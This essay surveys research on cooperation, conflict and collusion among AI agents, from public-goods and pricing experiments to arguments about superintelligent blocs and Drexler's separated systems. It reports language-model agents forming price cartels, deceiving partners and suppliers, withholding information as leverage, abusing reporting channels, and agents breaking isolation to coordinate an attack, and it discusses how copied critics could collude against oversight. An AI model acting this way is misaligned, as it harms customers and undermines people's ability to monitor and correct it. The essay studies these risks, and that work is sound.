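Ten agents hold 10 units each and decide how much to put into a shared pool. The pool triples and is split equally among all ten, whether they contributed or not. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one agent contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, it keeps its 10 and receives a tenth of the tripled pool of 270, so it ends with 37 while the others end with 27.

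*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has language models play a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Each unit an agent puts into the shared pool returns 0.3 units to every agent, including the one that gave it. If an agent contributes all 10 of its units, that leaves it 7 units worse off, whatever the others do, and gives each of the other nine 3 units.

A few agents could start cooperating without the rest. If four contribute together, each gets back 12, more than the 10 it began with. But any of the four would get 19 by letting the other three contribute alone, so each has an incentive not to contribute, just as in the large group.

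Repetition helps, as it does with two players. If everyone follows the grim trigger, a free-rider gains 7 once and then loses 20 in every later round, so contributing is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least 7/27, or about 0.26. This is lower than the 0.5 needed in the two-player game. But cooperation is fragile when agents make mistakes. If each of the ten agents has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, at least one does so in almost 10% of rounds, and cooperation lasts about ten rounds on average. With a hundred agents, it would last fewer than two.

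A fine of more than 7 also removes the temptation not to contribute, if the group can collect it. Modest concern for others does too. An agent that valued each of the other nine agents' payoffs at 26% of its own would contribute without any threat. This is lower than the 67% required in the two-player game because one agent's sacrifice here benefits nine others.

### Why rational agents fight

Fighting is more puzzling than free-riding because it destroys things that already exist, while free-riding only wastes an opportunity. James Fearon, the political scientist whose work Barnett cites in his case for AI rights, started from the fact that both sides suffer losses in a war, so some peaceful division should suit both better. Suppose two agents both want 100 units of computing power. Each has an even chance of winning a fight for them, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting.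 Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 units to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that.

Private information can make such a split impossible. Suppose agent A knows it would win a fight 80% of the time, while B thinks the odds are even. A won't accept less than 80 − 10 = 70 units and B won't accept less than 50 − 10 = 40, which adds up to 110 when only 100 are available. If A could prove its strength, B would expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a fight and would settle. But a weak A would also claim to be strong, so B has no reason to believe the claim. Proving strength can also reduce it, since an agent that reveals how it would break into its rival's servers gives the rival a chance to repair them.

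Agents that know everything about each other can still fight if they can't make binding promises. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. They have even odds of winning today, but both know that A will have an 80% chance next year. A will then be able to insist on 70, leaving B with at most 30, while B can expect 40 by attacking now. A would gladly promise B half, but nothing would hold A to the promise once it was stronger. An AI that improves quickly gives all its rivals the same reason to attack early.

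Software agents may have better remedies than states do. They might open their code to inspection, or hand control to a program that will carry out a promise automatically. Conitzer's programs, which cooperate only with matching code, are a simple case. Large neural networks are much harder to check, because nobody can yet read from a network's weights what it will do in every situation. An agent in a close race may also refuse to be the first to disclose anything. Agents may fight even when they are well informed and can trust each other's promises, because one wants to harm its rival or because each has committed in advance to accept no less than 60 of the 100 units. Any of this could happen between AIs that serve their owners faithfully, so aligning each AI with its owner doesn't guarantee peace.

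*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two self-driving cars swerve to the same side to let an ambulance through. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a bargain that would have suited them all, and may free-ride or fight instead. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete. Making agents better at cooperating should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it could make collusion worse.

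### Capability and cooperation

Early experiments gave little reason for optimism about cooperation among language models. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. That explanation suggested smarter models would do better.

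Another 2024 study, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, got mixed results from a donor game, in which one agent gives up something so that another can receive more. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and advised the newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The models came out around the same time, so the differences probably had more to do with how each company trained its model than with ability. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering were more likely than ordinary models to free-ride in public-goods games.

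*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, the largest comparison so far. It found that the models were about equally good at auctions, coordination and strategic reasoning, but their willingness to cooperate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who play a prisoner's dilemma once cooperate about 37% of the time.

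Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o to 39% with GPT-4.1 and 6% with GPT-5. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%, but that gap is harder to interpret because the large models played only against fixed programs, and only once in each condition, while the small ones also played against other language models.

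Nobody can punish a defection in the tenth and last round of these games, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, stopped completely. Byrnes warned that a selfish agent's record looks the same as a caring agent's as long as honesty benefits the selfish agent, and a partner who had watched only the first nine rounds couldn't have predicted this difference. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that Claude may not have realized that the last round is different.

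A model that usually reciprocates cooperation can still be too unforgiving to sustain it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. If two agents followed those rates and responded only to each other's last move, their cooperation would decline to about 38% over a long game, because defections would usually prompt retaliation. With the rates Affonso measured for Gemini 3 Flash, 84% and 0.3%, it would decline to about 2%.

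In all these games, agents give something up by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested a setting where they don't. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed four particular pieces for each task. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program that always requested the pieces it needed, always sent the pieces requested of it, and submitted tasks immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%.

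To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. In about 39% of its private notes, o3 discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Trade is a good way to deal with agents that want something in return, but the o3 agents had nothing to bargain over, and trying to trade reduced their output.

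The explanation is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary play but reached only 17% of the maximum once software made the requests. Its high response rate doesn't clearly suggest that it was uncooperative, and the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between general ability and performance in the game across eight models. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and they didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Still, these studies show no general trend between capability and cooperation. Ability helps an agent see the benefits of both cooperating and cheating, and the developer's training seems to strongly influence which it does.

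### Habits that look like cooperation

Some models cooperate without responding to the reasons for doing so. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, a disaster wiped out all their savings with a probability *p* that the agents knew.

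An agent that pays its fair share of 20 keeps 20 when the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each agent expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Paying is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above one half. In an earlier experiment, half of the human groups reached the target when *p* was 0.9 and none did when it was 0.1.

Most of the models didn't adjust their contributions to the level of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B each contributed about 20 units at every level, including zero risk, where contributing helped nobody. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than it needed to. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk, but it contributed the full share at a risk of 10%. In separate questions, several models correctly identified the choice with the higher expected payoff but didn't act on it.

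A habit of contributing one's share is useful when the risk is high, but it may depend on a sentence in the instructions. When the researchers told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from 21 units to almost nothing. It still contributed 20 at a risk of 90%, which was sensible. Qwen's contribution at that risk fell to 10, and its groups never reached the target. People who deploy an agent to serve their own interests will often give it an instruction like this.

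The experiment also tested groups of mixed models, which are closer to Sutton's diverse society than groups of copies. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. The Gemini agents contributed exactly enough, so the group fell short if one contribution was missing. Groups of Claude Haiku agents tended to contribute slightly more than needed and could still reach the target. Mixing models helped when the other agents were Qwen. Most groups of five Qwen agents reached the target when joined by a single Grok agent, which contributed more than its share and ended up with less than the Qwen agents.

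### When users copy the winners

Users may stop using agents that do badly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who see how much others earn and tend to copy those who earn more. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini first wrote strategies for three games, some for a user who wanted to benefit the group and others for a selfish user. The models then turned the strategies into code, so the simulation could run hundreds of agents with little computation.

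The table shows the population's welfare after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of four, chance sometimes brings together only users who want to benefit the group. They do so well that others copy them, even though each would have earned more by exploiting the other three. If half the population wants to benefit the group, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users. With groups of 64 this almost never happens, so selfish users almost always have someone to exploit.

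Part of the difference comes from the rules of the public-goods game. Contributions double before the group divides them, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Real public goods are often similar. For example, one household does little for the climate by cutting its own emissions. But group size would matter less if the total benefit grew with the number of members.

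Willis and colleagues also made their agents anonymous and gave them no way to talk, build reputations or punish anyone. Their results are therefore a warning about a society without institutions, and Sutton doesn't recommend that kind of society.

Huynh and colleagues found a similar conflict between individual and group success. The agent that contributes least in a group earns more than the others, so when six agents copied the highest earners, Qwen spread. At a risk of 90%, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, the reliable Gemini model spread at moderate and high risk. The larger population helped here because an agent's success depended on its results across many groups, and the groups stayed small.

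### What talk, memory and rewards change

Communication helps pairs of honest agents cooperate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B, play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Software reversed 10% of their moves, so no player could be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Neutral players resumed cooperating after only 9% of mutual defections when they couldn't exchange messages. The figure rose to 22% when they could, which let them announce that they wanted to start again.

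A deceptive agent used the same channel to promise cooperation and broke 84% of its promises. It gained little from this in pairs, because its partner could stop cooperating. In a group of four that had to keep a shared orchard clean, the three honest agents couldn't exclude the deceiver from the benefits. Its payoff rose from 3.76 points a round without messages to 7.13 with them, while each honest agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The group's total payoff still rose, because the deceiver gained more than the honest agents lost together.

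Reputation relies on memory, but remembering old defections can also keep agents from cooperating. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in one dilemma when it could see one past round, but only 25% of the time when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds it could see. The results for GPT-OSS varied widely between runs, and the models answered without reasoning first. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a longer record automatically makes agents more trustworthy partners.

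Punishment has helped people cooperate in experiments. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which players who could punish free-riders sustained cooperation, and later work by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in which subjects chose to move to groups with sanctions. The evidence for language models is more mixed. In the donor game, letting agents spend resources to punish each other helped some models but not others.

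Small rewards and clear instructions worked better in the information-sharing game. Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Telling agents exactly when to ask, send and submit doubled GPT-5 mini's output. Hiding how much the other agents had earned helped several weaker models but made Claude Sonnet 4 about 15% worse. The right remedy depends on whether an agent is unwilling or just disorganized, so a market for many kinds of agent would probably need several remedies.

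### Outcomes nobody chose

Agents can also harm people when every deal between them succeeds. In a 2021 essay the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies adopting software that gives managers good advice. The software soon manages the staff directly, and companies that allow this make decisions faster than those that keep people in charge. Automated companies increasingly trade with each other, first in materials, construction and utilities, and eventually supply each other with nearly everything they need. By the time people notice that this "production web" no longer serves them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It keeps growing and uses up farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air.

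Nobody in the story intends harm, and no machine has to rebel. The story has the same structure as the public-goods game if contributing means keeping people in charge. A company that removes them gains 7 whatever its competitors do, but if all ten companies remove them, each ends up with 10 instead of 30. Critch concludes that aligning individual systems is not enough, because the danger comes from a process that would continue even if any one company were replaced.

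The story assumes that people fail to act for a long time, even though shareholders and voters also need to breathe and a well-aligned AI would presumably warn its owner where things were heading. Governments have stopped profitable industries from poisoning people before. But warning one owner accomplishes little if the others carry on, and a government that got most of its tax revenue from automated companies would find it costly to restrain them.

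Carlsmith asks whether goodness can compete, and he distinguishes traps such as arms races from a harder problem. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement makes both better off, and he expects advanced technology to make such agreements easier. The harder problem is a rival that values expansion for its own sake, because no agreement will help against it. Carlsmith compares such rivals to locusts. An agent that wants to turn a galaxy into paperclips has a reason not to waste it, whereas a locust would burn the galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

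Good values may bring other handicaps. An agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one that doesn't, and an agent that protects fragile humans has a weakness its enemies can exploit. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents. He also finds those limits frightening, because someone would need the power to enforce them.

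The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful, because he thinks human kindness came from competition. Groups whose members helped each other beat groups whose members didn't, and feelings such as friendship and anger at cheats evolved because they kept those groups together. Hard competition also doesn't always produce a single ruthless winner. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are many species, partly because when one becomes common, others benefit from specializing against it.

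Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate better than people because they could exchange thoughts directly, remember every betrayal and inspect each other's minds. But he says cooperative values need certain conditions to evolve, including roughly equal power, gains from working together, and some way to detect and punish cheats. He also thinks people follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because it is too hard to work out when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out every time might never develop the rule, and would then behave like the agent Byrnes fears, which is honest only when honesty benefits it.

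The simulations by Willis and colleagues fit Millidge's account in groups of four, where cooperative groups prospered and others copied them, but contradict it in groups of 64. The evolutionary argument is also limited because competition between groups rewards kindness toward fellow members, like the cooperation within a well-organized army. If AIs formed the groups, people would benefit from this kindness only if they were members too.

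### Commons without a ruler

People have solved some of these problems without relying on evolution or a single ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who caught an offender kept half the fine. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Whoever was entitled to a good spot that day had good reason to watch for intruders, so the fishers largely enforced the rule themselves.

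Ostrom compared communities that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed. She found eight conditions that the successful ones mostly shared. The table applies each condition to AI agents.

| Ostrom's condition | What it would require among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Identities that an agent can't multiply by copying itself |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Different rules for, say, a computing cluster and a shared database |
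| A say in the rules for those who live under them | Votes that don't increase with the number of copies |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Records that other agents and people can check |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | Something to lose short of deletion |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts that keep up with software |
| Governments that respect the community's right to organize | Permission from the agents' owners and from the state |
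| Several layers of organization for large systems | Links between groups of agents and human institutions |

These cases are the best historical evidence for Sutton's view, since nobody told the villagers what to want. They also show that decentralized cooperation takes a lot of work, because the villagers had to watch each other, collect fines and go to court, usually under a state that could step in. They were also neighbors who expected their children to use the same pasture, and the groups ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people. An agent that can make a million copies of itself overnight would make nearly every condition in the table harder to meet.

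The closest test with AI agents is Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, which gave five agents a lake whose fish doubled between rounds, up to a maximum of 100 units. Each agent needed 7 units a round to survive. The agents could propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. With eight models and 40 runs, the share of communities that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 75% with lawmaking and 52.5% without it. The difference is promising but not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

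When the lake's capacity shrank to 56, the benefit of laws nearly disappeared. A lake that size yields 28 units a round, enough for exactly four agents. No community avoided starvation without laws, and only 2.5% did with them. The agents often proposed to expel someone but almost always voted against it. In a separate test with a fixed expulsion law, 8% of votes favored the law when the preview named the agent who would have to leave, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Survival was 15% when one agent could pass laws alone, but the increase could be due to chance.

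Two other changes helped more. Extended reasoning raised survival to 27.5%, so deliberation doesn't always make models worse at cooperating, though all the communities it saved had expelled somebody. A common treasury of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven surviving communities. The treasury could have covered the shortage of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. But the agents had to pass a law to spend it, they overfished about as much as before, and 29 of the 40 communities still failed.

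## Whether cooperating AIs would collude against people

Agents that cooperate well may also collude, harming people their rivalry should have protected. For example, two AI inspectors might agree to overlook each other's mistakes, or sellers might agree not to undercut each other. Researchers have studied price-fixing more than any other form of collusion because they can measure it exactly.

### A hundred buyers and a few sellers

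Suppose several sellers offer identical goods that cost them 1 each to make, and 100 buyers each want one and will pay up to 3. If every seller charges 3, any of them can take all the customers by charging 2.99. A rival can then charge 2.98, and the price keeps falling until it reaches 1, where a further cut would lose money. The buyers pay 1 for something worth 3 to them, and the sellers make no profit.

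If *n* sellers all keep the price at 3 instead, they make (3 − 1) × 100 = 200 a round between them, or 200/*n* each. All of that money comes from the buyers. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 200 once, but if the others then compete forever, it earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, sticking to the high price is worth (200/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total, so collusion holds when

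(200/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 200,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain a cartel, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9, and a hundred need 0.99. Each additional seller reduces every seller's share of the cartel's profit but not the amount a seller can gain by cheating, so buyers are safer when there are many sellers.

One honest seller can also protect buyers. If nine sellers charge 3 and a tenth charges 1.50, the tenth gets all the business unless the others lower their prices. But it has to be able to serve everyone. If it can supply only ten of 100 buyers, the other 90 still pay 3.

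### How software can hold a large cartel together

The threshold applies to the discount factor for one round, and software can make rounds very short. Suppose sellers value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's. If they set prices in an annual catalogue, a cartel can have at most ten members. If they check and change prices every day, the discount factor for one round rises to about 0.9997, which is enough for a cartel of more than 3,000. The sellers are no more patient, but one that undercuts the others now gains for only a day instead of a year. Secret discounts make collusion harder because they take longer to detect. If ten sellers need two rounds to notice a cheat instead of one, the discount factor they need rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

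Copies of one model might not need to punish each other to keep prices high. Suppose ten sellers use the same model with the same information, and each expects the others to make whatever choice it makes. Each then expects to earn 20 by charging 3 but only 19.90 by charging 2.99, because all ten would cut their price together, so none expects to gain by undercutting. However, one copy's choice doesn't cause the others', and an agent that treated its rivals' prices as fixed would still undercut them.

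Programs that can read each other's code could also collude in another way, based on the matching programs that Conitzer describes. Each seller's program could charge 3 if all the others were identical to it, and 1 otherwise. If a seller altered its program to cheat, the others would immediately charge 1, so the cartel would hold even in a single round.

Courts make collusion harder by refusing to enforce illegal agreements, so a seller can't sue its partners for breaking one. Smart contracts could get around this, because a program can seize a bond whether or not the deal is legal. In the cartel of ten, a bond of 180 each would make a single undercut unprofitable. The bonds and permanent records that Google DeepMind's researchers propose for honest trade could therefore also help a cartel, unless someone checks what the contracts are for.

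### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists found signs of collusion between programs before language models were able to run a shop. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with sellers that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and they later returned to the high price.

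Programs can also arrive at such results without anything like a plan. Fortune reports on a study in which simulated trading bots stuck to cautious trades even when more aggressive ones looked more profitable. The study called this "artificial stupidity", and its co-author Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at Wharton, said it benefited the bots in the long run.

Some critics think pricing programs only appear to collude, because they stop experimenting too soon. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven learning algorithms other than Q-learning, in every pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended near the competitive price. But algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million rounds to get there,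 and a shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than 11 years to complete 100,000.

Language models need far less time to reach high prices. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran Calvano's two-seller market for 300 rounds with GPT-4 agents. Each agent received the recent history, its own notes and instructions to maximize long-run profit. By Lee's account, such agents reach prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. Their notes included concerns about price wars, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

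A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Lee cites, also provides some evidence from real businesses. In places with two competing firms, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the simulations, but the study couldn't show what the programs were doing.

### Whether numbers still protect buyers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and were instructed to care about long-run profit. The table compares their results with the discount factors from the example above.

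| Sellers | Discount factor needed in the example | Price above the competitive level in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

Collusion had almost disappeared with five sellers, as the theory suggests. The unexpected rise from two sellers to three is possible because a larger group has more to gain from colluding. Lee calculates that in a similar market, full collusion would raise the price by 31% with two sellers (from 1.47 to 1.93) and by 54% with four (from 1.33 to 2.05). Three sellers can therefore raise prices by a larger percentage than two, even if they collude less perfectly.

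Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a less reassuring result with three to eight agents that all had the same wholesale costs. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed minimum, because honest competitors with the same costs would also end up charging the same price.

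AI agents seem to collude much more easily when they can message each other. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. Every model in the test used the messaging channel to negotiate and enforce minimum prices.

### Mixing different models

A market in which every seller uses the same model is the easiest to study, but Sutton's argument is about agents that differ. Lee tested four small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each market, four sellers competed for 200 rounds and couldn't send messages. Lee ran a market for each model on its own, a market split evenly between each pair of models, and a market in which each seller used a different model. The sellers' products differed slightly, so a seller that cut its price won some, but not all, of its rivals' customers.

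That makes cheating less tempting than in the example with identical goods. If all four sellers charge the best collusive price, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, and each seller earns 0.08 once they all compete. The discount factor needed to deter that cut is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical goods.

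Lee measured what share of the extra profit from perfect collusion each market captured. Markets of Claude agents captured 79%, Gemini agents 72%, and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but their customers didn't benefit, because the agents let prices drift so high that they lost sales.

Mixing models didn't reduce collusion on average. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and others followed. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also found that two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling.

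Gemini raised the price but earned the least of the three models that colluded. The other sellers undercut it by a few cents, and once the market had settled, it responded to new undercutting only about one time in five. A court that punished whoever raised the price first would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

Keppo and colleagues found that differences in what agents know and how far ahead they plan protected buyers better than a difference in ability did. Two patient agents with the same information raised prices by 22%. The increase fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, to 7% when one had less data about the market, and to between 2% and 8% when a Q-learning program replaced one of them. It was still 21% when a large version of the model was paired with one less than half its size, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

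Whether agents collude also depends on how companies set them up. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every round after reading the full list of past prices, including their rivals'. They moved toward the competitive price when they updated only every 25 rounds, worked from a summary, and chose a range of prices with a probability for each. Agents with the full list could more easily establish and keep a high price, whereas those working from summaries mostly learned that their attempts to raise prices had failed. When the researchers mixed the two setups, one agent sometimes set a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

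It is less clear whether telling agents not to collude is enough. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which instructions forbidding collusion had no effect, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. The two studies used different markets, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

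### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a test called Vending-Bench Arena in which AI models operate competing vending machines side by side for a simulated year. Each model buys stock from suppliers and can email its competitors, and its only goal is to make money.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells an episode in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol to management, because this was competition, not fraud. When Opus lowered its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

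Customers benefited a little from the betrayal, which is how rivalry is supposed to protect them. But the episode is discouraging for David Brin's idea of having AIs report each other. Opus could have reported Sol but chose not to. Sol used the reporting channel to attack a competitor for doing what Sol had just done itself. Neither had much reason to report honestly, since management offered no reward and answered every message by saying it might or might not act.

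Willingness to collude changed quickly from one model to the next. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In five Arena games, only Fable 5 proposed a cartel; Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either, though they and Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers.

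Developers can evidently influence this behavior through training. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that Anthropic traced the cartels and threats to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. Training meant to protect the model from exploitation thus seems to have taught it to exploit others. Anderson says the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs found four cartels in twelve runs, which suggests that it only became less common.

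Models may behave differently when they know that nobody real will suffer. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip payments to customers who were "part of the simulation anyway". But knowing that collusion was wrong didn't reliably prevent it. The model ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilization.

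### Yudkowsky's bloc of superintelligences

Collusion over who controls the world would be much worse than a price cartel, which takes money from people who can still complain, sue or buy elsewhere. Unsanctioned cooperation has already happened outside simulated shops. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined an attack on another company.

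Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, expects much more capable systems to cooperate deliberately. In a 2022 list of reasons AI is likely to be lethal, he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity, and thought they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with people. He argued that setting them against each other would stop working once they could reason reliably about each other's code.

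As Fearon argued about states, two such AIs would both do better by dividing resources than by fighting over them. An AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples could make the deal permanent by building a successor that wanted equal amounts of both, or by changing their own goals to match. Each would inspect the other's code to make sure it kept the bargain, and from then on the two would act as one agent.

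People couldn't easily join such a deal, because they can't check a superintelligence's code or let it inspect their minds. The AIs would therefore have less reason to trust people's promises than each other's. Sutton considers different goals a source of gain. They would still produce gains from trade here, but only the AIs would share them.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, thinks this could happen but doubts it would happen soon. An AI's values may not fit into a formula that others can read and combine with their own, and an AI might show its partners one program while running another. He also thinks AIs of roughly human ability are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because evolution strongly favored people who could understand other people, and developers emphasize that skill less in AIs. He expects a delay of unknown length before AIs form anything like a single bloc,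 and isn't sure how much people could do in that time.

### Drexler's separated systems

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people can easily prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, if they organize the work properly. He was writing about oracles, which answer questions and don't pursue goals of their own in the world. In his proposal, several different systems would compete to propose answers, and other systems would look for flaws. Each system would start every problem with no memory of earlier ones and receive only the information it needed.

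These measures remove the conditions a cartel relies on. A system without memory can't reward a partner for keeping quiet last time, so its partner has less reason to expect that colluding now will bring a later reward. A system that knows little about its situation may not know whether it has a partner at all. A single critic that reports a flaw can ruin the plan, just as one seller with enough stock can break a cartel.

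However, the critics have to differ from each other. Suppose a harmful plan gets through only if ten critics all stay silent, and each has a 70% chance of doing so. The plan gets through less than 3% of the time if they decide independently, but 70% of the time if they are copies that always make the same decision. Copies could also collude without memory or messages, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

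McCluskey finds Drexler's approach more promising than relying on checks and balances alone. He doesn't think it would be too burdensome for developers, but he doubts that a typical developer would adopt it unless many people were worried about AI collusion. He estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

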